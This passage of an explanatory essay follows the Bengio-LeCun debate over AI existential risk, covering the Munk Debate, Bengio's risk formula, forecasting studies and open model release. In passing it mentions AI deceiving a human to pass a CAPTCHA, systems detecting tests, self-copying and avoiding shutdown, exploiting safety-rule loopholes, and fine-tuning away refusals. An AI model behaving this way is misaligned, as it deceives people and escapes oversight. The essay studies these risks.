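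The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of a number of months, but this prohibition has no end date. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Bengio's reasons. He thought the most advanced systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He wanted scientists to learn how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misuse or bad goals, and he wanted the public to have more say.

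LeCun is not among the signatories the institute highlights, and he does not seem to have responded to the statement directly. The Decoder's report on the statement mentions his recent attack on Amodei, whom he called "intellectually dishonest" for warning about the dangers of human-level AI while building it. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at the technology fair VivaTech that people who expect scaled-up LLMs to become superintelligent were "hypnotized".

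His earlier argument about seat belts applies more strongly to the statement than to a six-month pause. If people can learn to make a machine safe only by building early versions of it, a prohibition that requires a consensus on safety first might never end. Supporters can reply that the prohibition doesn't cover weaker systems, so researchers could test their methods on those. The two sides would then disagree about whether methods that work on weaker systems will still work on much stronger ones. A consensus would also need to include most of the people who now disagree, and the dispute between Bengio and LeCun shows that this is far off.

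### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Bengio's next joint warning was a research paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which examines what might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors also include Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

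The authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress taking place in months or less. Only a few thousand people develop the most advanced models. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, fully automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build more capable systems.

Whether this produces an explosion depends on how much each generation speeds up the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first automated generation takes 12 months to develop a successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, stays below 24 months however many generations there are. But if improvements get harder to find as fast as the researchers get better, every generation still takes 12 months and there is no explosion. InfoCom reports that the authors consider the outcome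 uncertain, and that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could all slow or prevent it.

The paper groups the dangers under three headings: capabilities that outpace society's ability to adapt, a permanent loss of control over very powerful systems, and a small lead in AI that turns into a decisive advantage for one company or state. It calls for auditors inside the companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI is doing, and ways for governments to limit the pace. Like the pause letter, it gives people who don't expect extinction other reasons to support its proposals.

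In 2023 LeCun doubted that his friend Bengio worried about a hard takeoff. Bengio has since co-written a paper describing something close to one, an acceleration from years to months that might end in a permanent loss of control, so LeCun's description no longer fits. The paper calls the event uncertain, and Bengio's co-authorship doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

LeCun took no part in writing the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He doesn't seem to have replied to it in detail either, though his remark about having zero concerns over extinction came soon afterwards. His usual argument, that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, would not be enough to answer it. Systems built on LLMs could speed up AI research without reaching human level themselves, and they might help to discover the world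 models LeCun is looking for. At VivaTech he accepted that LLMs were superhuman at some coding, and coding is a large part of AI research. He could still argue that the field mostly lacks new ideas, so faster coding would shorten the experiments but people would have to work out which ones to run.

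## The Munk Debate of June 2023

About three weeks after Bengio signed the extinction statement, he and LeCun debated the danger in person. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held the event on 22 June 2023 at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio spoke for the motion with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also headed the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies AI and human cognition.

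Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and less time for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. In the blog post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), von Wendt, who sides with Bengio, considers the debate fair and the moderation professional. Griffiths, who moderated, had already heard many of the arguments in his interviews with the speakers. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is an automatic summary of the recording, though it doesn't always make clear who is speaking.

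### How large a risk counts as a threat

The moderator used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Under this definition, a permanent loss of human control would count even if everyone survived, but a disaster that killed 1% of humanity might not.

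Nobody defined how probable the harm had to be for the motion to be true. *Munk Debate on AI*, a later blog post, quotes Tegmark as saying "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". These claims are compatible, and an audience member who put the risk at 0.5% could honestly have voted either way.

LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. Mitchell declined to give a number. Her side accepted that nobody could call the risk exactly zero, but thought it too small to justify a pause.

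### Turbojets

LeCun told Griffiths that his main point would be that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem". He compared it to making jet engines reliable, which passengers trust today because engineers spent enormous resources on them. He claimed by this analogy that engineers can solve a hard safety problem and, as in his remark about 1930, that they can't solve it before the machine exists.

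In reply, Bengio told Griffiths that he didn't know when superhuman AI would arrive, but that he would worry even if it was 20 years away, because preparation takes time and countries had spent decades doing little about climate change. He thought the work had to start "whether it's three years or 30 years".

Two days after the debate, in his FAQ, Bengio took up a version of LeCun's analogy, asking whether anyone could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew. He wrote that he used to think exactly like this. But he pointed out that people had proposed ways to control atomic power in the 1910s, long before anyone could release it, and that rules for dangerous biological agents don't depend on knowing the exact pathogen. He argued that governments could likewise license AI developers, audit them and require tests of dangerous capabilities without knowing how a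 superhuman machine would work. He also thought that a technology with over 100 million users was well past the Wright brothers' stage.

LeCun and Bengio were partly talking about different kinds of preparation. As LeCun said, an engineer can't design the brakes for an unknown machine. But a parliament can set up an inspectorate in advance, and Bengio worried about how long that would take. Early rules may still fit the technology badly. Bengio himself mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects and hardest to control afterwards.

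Tegmark had a different objection to the analogy. In his opening statement he said that the "blast radius" of technology grows as it becomes more powerful, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from failures, and an engine failure kills at most the people on one aircraft and some on the ground. Tegmark thought this method would not work for superhuman AI, because people might not survive the first serious failure.

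LeCun answered that nobody would build such a machine in one step. Developers would start with one about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved well, and only then build a smarter one. This is a good reply to Tegmark if the steps are small and a test at one level predicts behaviour at the next. Bengio doubted the steps would be small, because he feared a better algorithm could produce a sudden jump. The tests may also fail to predict behaviour at the next level, since a human-level machine might work out that it is being tested, which a mouse-level one can't do.

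### Whether people would build an unsafe machine

LeCun told Griffiths that if developers found they couldn't make human-level AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". He gave the example of nuclear propulsion. In the 1950s, people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the American government funded Project Orion, a plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. LeCun said they gave up both ideas because of radiation and the risk of spreading nuclear technology. He argued that people don't want dangerous machines, so there is no incentive to build them "except if you have bad intentions".

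Tegmark replied that a company that replaces its workers with better machines will outcompete one that doesn't, and that the same will later be true of companies with AI chief executives, armies with AI generals and countries with AI governments. Each decision to hand over control would make sense to the people making it, but in the end humans would no longer run anything and the economy would no longer need them. Tegmark called this the most obvious way for AI to wipe people out and said it got remarkably little discussion.

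Tegmark's story could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted, so a rule against building unsafe machines wouldn't prevent it. LeCun's side answered that it was unclear whether companies using AI would perform better, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to think. Tegmark's side replied that people could switch to mental work when machines became stronger than them, but that superhuman AI would leave them nothing to switch to. The calculator is a weak precedent for superhuman AI because it took over one task and left people to decide what to calculate.

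LeCun's nuclear example also supports him less than he thought. Governments gave up nuclear-powered cars but kept nuclear weapons, largely because their rivals had them. Tegmark gave better evidence that people can refuse to build something dangerous. He told Griffiths that biologists got together to ban biological weapons in the 1970s and decided not to clone humans, although cloning could have made a lot of money. But a ban applies to competitors too, and LeCun didn't explain who would make every AI developer refuse. Tegmark, like Bengio, wanted governments to regulate AI companies much as they regulate drug companies.

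Bengio's main concern was the people with bad intentions, whom LeCun had treated as an exception. Bengio told Griffiths that once very powerful AI was easy to obtain, it was "almost certain" that somebody would use it to cause a major catastrophe, out of malice or a misunderstanding of AI. Tegmark mentioned mass shooters, who already try to kill as many people as they can. LeCun therefore needed a separate argument about defence.

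### Attack and defence

LeCun accepted that malicious users were a danger, but said this had been true since an early human first picked up a bone as a weapon, and that people had always found countermeasures. He argued that good people were more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so they would have more powerful AI. Social networks already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech, and he said the share they removed automatically had grown a lot. He also pointed out that QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, had spread its claims without AI.

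His opponents objected that attackers may have the advantage. The reply was that they sometimes do, but that there is no reason to assume they always will with AI. That is true, but the case for the motion doesn't require attackers to have the advantage every time. Content moderation is also an easy test for a defender, because a network that removes 95% of terrorist videos has done well, and the ones it misses do limited harm. If a single attack could kill millions of people, even a defence that stops 99% of attacks wouldn't be enough, because the probability that at least one of 100 independent attacks gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

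Mitchell doubted that AI would help an attacker much. She said that a terrorist can already find instructions online for making weapons, and that a plan to destroy humanity would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She told Griffiths that misuse was the only plausible route to an existential catastrophe, but she didn't think AI gave people a uniquely powerful new way to cause one.

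This argument works well for a chatbot that only repeats what is already online, but an expert assistant that could find the mistakes in somebody's plan would add more. In the FAQ, Bengio also answers that society developed its defences against human criminals, and that nobody knows how well they would work against a stronger intelligence. A machine also doesn't need a robot body to act in the world. Bengio points out that it could pay people to do things for it, and that organised criminals might do the work without knowing their client was a machine.

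### LeCun and Mitchell against the same motion

LeCun and Mitchell gave the same answer for different reasons. In the open discussion, someone compared the situation to sailing towards a waterfall. Bengio was warning of the waterfall, Mitchell doubted that it existed, and a third view, close to LeCun's, was that the crew would find a solution when they got nearer. The table is based on the interviews and on von Wendt's comparison of the speakers.

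| Question | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Will superhuman AI come in the foreseeable future? | Yes, though important parts are missing | No |
| Would it seek power? | No, designers will make it docile | No, AI has no will of its own |
| Does misuse pose an existential threat? | No, good people will have better AI | No, AI won't make existing threats much worse |
| What is wrong with taking the threat seriously? | Too much caution holds back useful technology | It distracts people from harms that AI already does |

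Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives his impression of each speaker's forecast in *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023). He agreed with Bengio and Tegmark about the motion, and had written the blog post that disputes the safety of LeCun's proposed design. By his account, Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in the same period, though not through LLMs. Mitchell also thought LLMs were a dead end, but expected LeCun's approach to fail too. If Byrnes is right, LeCun was closer on timing to Bengio than to Mitchell, his debate partner.

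Mitchell also made an argument that LeCun's design doesn't depend on. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks common sense. A machine that could fix climate change, she argued, would also understand that people didn't want to die in the process. She had argued similarly in an earlier debate with Russell, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. There she said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe for a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have.

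Byrnes replies that "common sense" covers both knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and caring about what is right. A clever sociopath knows that other people object to murder, but the knowledge doesn't stop him. LeCun's own objective-driven design has hard-wired constraints and emotions such as empathy, which would be unnecessary if intelligence alone made machines behave well.

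Mitchell's argument was stronger when she examined what existing systems had done. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. She looked into the story and told Griffiths that GPT-4 had no access to the web, and that a human had typed everything in and suggested using the hiring site TaskRabbit. This correction shows that GPT-4 had much less autonomy than readers might have thought, but not that later systems would have as little. Her opponents pointed out that a simple program around a chatbot could already give it goals.

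Two speakers can defeat a motion without agreeing, as long as one of them is right. If there is an 80% chance that Mitchell is right that superhuman machines are too far off to matter, and an independent 80% chance that LeCun is right that designers will make them safe, there is a 4% chance that both are wrong. That is much less than 20% but still far from negligible. Mitchell's argument is also limited because the motion had no deadline, and she told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years.

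### The vote

At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. In answer to a separate question, 92% said they might change their minds. The audience was supposed to vote again on their phones after the closing statements, but the system failed, so the moderator asked for a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the hands visible behind the stage and found almost a tie. According to Video Highlight, the moderator called the debate a draw for the time being and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket.

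The first reported result was 61% for and 39% against, and a later tally gave 64% and 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, since the side that gains support wins the debate. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives the gain as 4%, which may only reflect rounding. Nearly two-thirds of voters still thought AI research posed an existential threat.

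The vote is poor evidence that LeCun's side argued better. Von Wendt didn't know how many people had returned the email ballot, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Even if 500 people had replied and were a random sample, the margin of error would have been about four points, more than the swing. People who buy tickets to a debate about AI are also not typical of the public.

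Munk Debates (2023) announced six days after the event that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3% is only the net change. If 13 of 100 voters had moved away from the motion and 10 towards it, the net change would be the same, even though 23 had changed their minds.

Von Wendt suspected that LeCun and Mitchell's differences had helped them, because LeCun seemed moderate next to a partner who dismissed the danger altogether. Bengio replied to correct von Wendt's post, which had said that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. Bengio explained that the range was for superhuman AI and wasn't his own estimate. He had got it by asking for a show of hands from researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

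### Bengio's formula

In his FAQ, Bengio separates these two probabilities. He asks experts to estimate four others, all on the assumption that there is no major change in regulation:

- PA is the probability that within 10 years people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the probability, if that happens, that someone will intentionally tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
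- PC is the probability, again if such systems are possible, that someone will give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- PD is the probability that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even if someone has done one of these things.

The risk is then approximately:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

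The middle part is the probability that at least one of the two dangerous events happens. It is 1 minus the product of the chance that nobody gives a malicious order and the chance that nobody creates a misaligned machine. This treats the two events as independent once superhuman AI is possible. The last part is the probability that the defences fail.

Two sets of invented inputs show how far apart the answers can be:

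| | PA | PB | PC | PD | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 | 7.5% |
| Less worried | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.05 | about 0.3% |

Neither person holds an extreme view, but one estimate is about 27 times the other. The difference in PA accounts for a factor of 5 and the difference in the defences for a factor of 4. The middle part contributes only a factor of about 1.4, because the less worried person still thinks there is an even chance that someone will misuse the machine on purpose.

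The workshop's range of 10 to 50% was an estimate of something like PA. Combined with the worried person's other inputs, it gives a 1.5 to 7.5% risk of catastrophe. Bengio's catastrophes include severe damage to democracy and human rights, so even this figure is not a probability of extinction.

LeCun and Bengio did not differ much on PB, since LeCun had agreed that some people would try to do harm with AI. They may have differed somewhat on PA, since LeCun rejected the idea that scaled-up LLMs would reach human level, but the formula doesn't depend on which kind of AI gets there. They disagreed most clearly about PC and PD. LeCun expected designers to make machines that stay under control, and he expected good people with better AI to stop the rest.

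If LeCun is completely right about misaligned machines, PC is zero. With the worried person's other inputs, the risk then falls only from 7.5% to 5%, because someone may still misuse an obedient machine. If PD rises from 0.8 to 0.99 instead, the risk falls to about 0.4%. With these numbers, LeCun's claim that good people will have better AI lowers the risk much more than his claim that machines won't want to dominate.

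The two claims are connected, though, because safe AI can't defend anyone until somebody knows how to build it, as both Bengio and Byrnes point out. If LeCun's method of controlling machines works, it lowers PC and also provides safe AI for defense, which raises PD. If it fails, both of his protections weaken. A person who chooses the four numbers separately can easily miss this connection.

The asteroid comparison requires very high confidence in the defences. With the less worried person's other inputs, a risk of one in 100 million means the defences fail about once in 5.5 million cases. This calculation is a little unfair to LeCun, because he was talking about the end of humanity and the formula also covers smaller catastrophes. If only one in 100 of these catastrophes threatened humanity's existence, the defences could fail about once in 55,000 cases. LeCun could also reach his number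 with a far lower PA, but he didn't seem to think human-level AI was that unlikely.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Bengio suggests polling experts, multiplying each expert's inputs together, and averaging the results. The two risks in the table average about 3.9%. Averaging the inputs before multiplying would give 2.4%, because it ignores that the person who expects superhuman AI sooner also trusts the defences less.

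He adds that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If many people each have the same small, independent chance of doing something dangerous, and the chance that at least one of them does is 75%, then with a thousandth as many people it would be about 0.14%, or about 540 times lower. This assumes that the people who keep their access are no more dangerous than those who lose it. On stage, LeCun had argued for the opposite policy, saying that future AI should be open like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing to and checking it.

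### How the sides talked past each other

The assumption of no major change in regulation also relates to the first misunderstanding Byrnes found in the debate. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires in a city. An outsider may say that fires aren't a big problem because they rarely spread, but they rarely spread because of the work of a fire chief who thinks about them constantly.

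Bengio had made a similar point on stage. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes him as saying it was interesting that LeCun was "proposing solutions to the safety problem", because this implied that there was a problem to fix. The two men still disagreed about how hard it was to fix. LeCun was confident in his proposed solution, although he had admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built it.

Byrnes also complained that all four speakers kept changing the subject to when dangerous AI would arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. He writes that if astronomers found a giant meteor that would hit Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that worry only makes sense if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. Bengio had said in his interview that he would worry either way. But he had changed his mind because of a shorter forecast,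 so an audience could easily conclude that the danger depended on the date.

Policy was another distraction, because the speakers kept switching between the questions of whether the risk existed and whether governments should restrict research. Byrnes put the probability of human extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%, yet weakly opposed the proposed ban on large training runs.

Mitchell repeatedly said that talk of extinction distracted from disinformation, bias and other harms that AI was already causing. Byrnes thinks this argument assumes an answer to how large the risk of extinction is, because a risk over 10% would deserve attention whatever else is wrong, while a risk of practically zero would deserve none even in a world without disinformation. Mitchell's argument is stronger as a warning to a government with limited time and staff. Bengio preferred rules that would cover both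 present harms and future catastrophes.

Mitchell also asked for scientific evidence and compared warnings about AI to unfounded fears of vaccines. Byrnes answers with an imaginary fleet of alien spaceships that comes closer to Earth every year. No tested mathematical model could give the chance that the aliens would wipe people out, but it would be foolish to call the chance negligible. The example shows that a danger can be serious before anyone has measured it, but not that AI is such a danger. The analogy is also imperfect, because everyone can see the ships.

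Byrnes thought his main remaining disagreement with LeCun was technical, because he expected LeCun's design to produce machines that pursued their own interests. He would have tried to persuade Mitchell that nobody should be 99% sure that human-level AI is more than 30 years away, and that 30 years from now is still in the foreseeable future.

### Whether more discussion would have helped

The debate lasted two hours. Just before it, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how people make predictions, held a much longer discussion about the danger of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events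 in many fields, while the worried participants were all specialists.

For eight weeks the participants read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to the worried group's change. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after GPT-4. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament also didn't materially move either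 side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI would probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for a machine to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last three are close to the terms PC and PD on which Bengio and LeCun differed.

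The participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect them. Years of progress without such a result would reassure the worried group.

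The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and recruited the worried ones mostly through the funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, so the group doesn't represent everyone who argues about AI. But the result makes it hard to believe that Bengio and LeCun would have agreed given more time.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups also had different views of history. The sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly and that sudden extinction is therefore unlikely. The worried participants thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both views came up in Toronto, where LeCun talked about decades of work on jet engines and his opponents brought up mammoths.

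The forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included very low human well-being and the loss of half the population as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the worried group gave 40%. Many sceptics also considered their own low forecasts for this century worryingly high.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect a trusted colleague to change his mind only when he has learned something important. By that standard, LeCun had strong evidence by June 2023, because both colleagues who shared his Turing Award had changed their minds. He told Griffiths that he disagreed with each of them.

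## The October 2023 dispute over safety and open release

In mid-October 2023, almost four months after the Munk Debate, LeCun wrote on Facebook that the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers, who believed in the technology's power and reliability, should speak up. The post drew more than 150 comments, and the technology site VentureBeat summarised the argument between LeCun and Bengio that followed.

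Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design AI systems that were both powerful and safe, and that safety research and governance needed major investment. He also questioned the open release of powerful systems, which he compared to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun answered that researchers should design systems to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, and that a lot of money was already going into this. He rejected the comparison with weapons, saying that people build AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm.

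Bengio and LeCun may have been counting different things as safety spending. A company that trains a chatbot not to insult customers is spending money on safety, but that work does little to show how people could control a machine more capable than themselves. Later that month, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety, VentureBeat reported.

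LeCun's answer about weapons addressed the purpose of AI, but Bengio was worried about how people could misuse it. A program built to design medicines might also help somebody design a poison. Language models, however, have far more uses than weapons do. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, defended comparing AI to weapons. Bengio agreed with him and added that restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm, though nobody could eliminate the risk.

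### The posts on X

Two weeks later the argument moved to the social network X, in the same week that President Biden issued an executive order on AI and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called it an important week for the debate. Tegmark, Bengio's partner in the Munk Debate, thanked European leaders for realising that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the case for existential risk.

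According to posts reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun replied on 29 October that the lobbyists were Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Two days later he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research, open-source code and open models. Hinton sarcastically suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones, a parody of LeCun's argument in Toronto that good people will have better AI.

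On 2 November Bengio responded in an interview for Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He said LeCun was claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows", and that making such claims without strong evidence was dangerous. He also said he completely agreed with LeCun's timeline for human-level AI, which Bengio gave as a few years to a few decades. He ranked existential risk first and called the concentration of power, which LeCun considered the real catastrophe, "the number two problem".

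### What open release allows and why nobody can undo it

People use a closed model through its developer's computers, so the developer can see and screen their requests, block anyone who misuses the model and change the model quickly. After an open release, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model's parameters and run it privately. Meta had released its language model Llama 2 this way in July 2023, although Fast Company Middle East noted that it did not release the training data.

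A hospital could run such a model without sending patient records to another company. A start-up could adapt it to a specialised task, and a university could adapt it to a language the developer had neglected. Researchers can also examine and modify its parameters. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to China's open models would be a "big problem for doing research".

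The same freedom lets people remove the safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, but someone who has the parameters can fine-tune it (train it a little further) until it stops refusing. Developers of closed models also use separate, smaller models to screen requests. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) explains that developers cannot enforce such guardrails on an open model, since whoever runs it can leave them out.

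The developer also can't recall the copies. If someone finds a dangerous flaw after an open release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio accepts that people can abuse closed systems too, but argues that open ones are easier to attack and that their developers can't repair them after release.

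### Concentrated control

LeCun had recommended the "free exchange" of trained models to the US Senate that September, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. He expects AI assistants to replace search engines and websites as people's main source of information. Every assistant has biases, because its developers must choose what it learns from and how it answers. If a few companies on the American West Coast and in China control all the assistants, he argues, they will control everyone's "digital diet". The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* quotes him as saying that this prospect "keeps me up at night". According to Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), he told an audience that open systems would let people choose among biases, as they do when they read different newspapers.

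This is a serious political argument, and it doesn't depend on whether machines could become dangerous. Bengio shares the worry but doubts that open release would solve the problem. In his essay, he points out that the cost of training the best models is growing exponentially, so only a few organisations will be able to train them, and those organisations will have immense power. An open model gives outsiders a copy, but they still depend on its developer to publish the next one. In 2026, for example, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed system. It cited security reasons, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026).

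The two men would spread the power in different ways. Bengio relies on governments to restrain the companies. He wants the law to force leading developers to share their governance with outside groups and reveal what their models can do. Trusted researchers could study the models without taking copies away. LeCun wants countries to train a shared open model together, and he relies on this loose coalition to keep up with the companies. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he described Project Tapestry, an effort to do this. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the others only parameters, not the data itself.

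Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023, conceded that people can abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary technology. It said that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and called it naive or even dangerous to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm. LeCun signed, as did Ng and two researchers connected with Mila, Bengio's institute. Bengio is not listed among the prominent signatories.

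The statement's signatories said they had "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and Bengio could have accepted their calls for independent research and public scrutiny. Their claim about safety fits ordinary open-source software better than it fits AI. When somebody finds a security flaw in a web browser, people install the repaired version because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who uses a language model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version.

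### How capable the released models will be

In 2024 Bengio and LeCun did not disagree much about existing models. Bengio wrote in his July essay that open release was plausibly helping safety more than harming it, because academic researchers benefited from it and current systems did not seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He thought it obvious, for anyone who believes in democracy, that elected governments rather than company heads should decide when that was no longer true.

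LeCun didn't expect the question to become urgent for language models. He thought company leaders wrongly believed that superhuman AI was "just around the corner" and would resemble current LLMs. He also doubted that those models added much to what criminals could already do. In posts collected on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, he wrote that an LLM might save someone a little time finding instructions for a biological weapon, but the laboratory work would still be hard. He expected software to become more secure if AI became good at finding security holes.

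A rough calculation shows how much depends on these forecasts. Let *d* be the probability that a model could cause a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *W* the cost of withholding it for a year while experts find out. Releasing it immediately is the better choice if:

d × L < W

If the loss is 1,000 and the harm from withholding is 10, the limit for *d* is 1%. A person who fears concentrated control as much as LeCun does might put the harm from withholding at 100, which raises the limit to 10%. LeCun therefore has reason to favour release both because he thinks the models are weak and because he thinks keeping them closed does great harm. Bengio thinks *d* could rise quickly from one generation of models to the next. The formula holds only if a year of testing would reveal the danger and nobody else would release a similar model in that time.

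This also explains how they could agree about when human-level AI might arrive and still disagree about releasing Llama's successors. If LLMs never reach human level, publishing them is fairly harmless, even if another kind of machine reaches it in 2035. But LeCun is trying to build that other kind, and TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that his new company is open source too. If the company published a complete objective-driven system, someone could remove the guardrails meant to make it safe, and his claim that LLMs are weak would no longer be relevant.

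### Bengio's answers to his critics

Most of Bengio's July 2024 essay is about objections to taking AI risk seriously. He had heard many of them in his debates with LeCun, whom he calls a friend. He says the stakes are so high that people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

As he did in 2023, Bengio tells people who think human-level AI is decades away that the missing step may be small and that preparation takes time. He now describes that step as combining GPT-4's knowledge and language with AlphaGo's ability to plan. He also says AI could take over AI research and speed it up, a possibility he and his co-authors would examine in their 2026 paper.

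Others trust companies to build only well-behaved machines, as LeCun did in 2019. Bengio cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and oil companies' record on the climate as cases in which profit and safety conflicted. He also returns to his comparison with a contract, and expects loopholes to matter only when a machine can't easily achieve its goal while obeying every interpretation of a safety rule. Such a machine, he says, is likely to find an interpretation that respects the wording but defeats the purpose.

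Some critics compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a minute probability decisive. Bengio replies that the probability isn't minute, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%. He accepts that such guesses can't settle policy alone. He also disputes the argument that safety measures would let China win the race. He thinks both sides have a reason to cooperate on safety because a rogue machine could do harm across borders, though he admits that they may still fear each other more than they fear a speculative loss of control.

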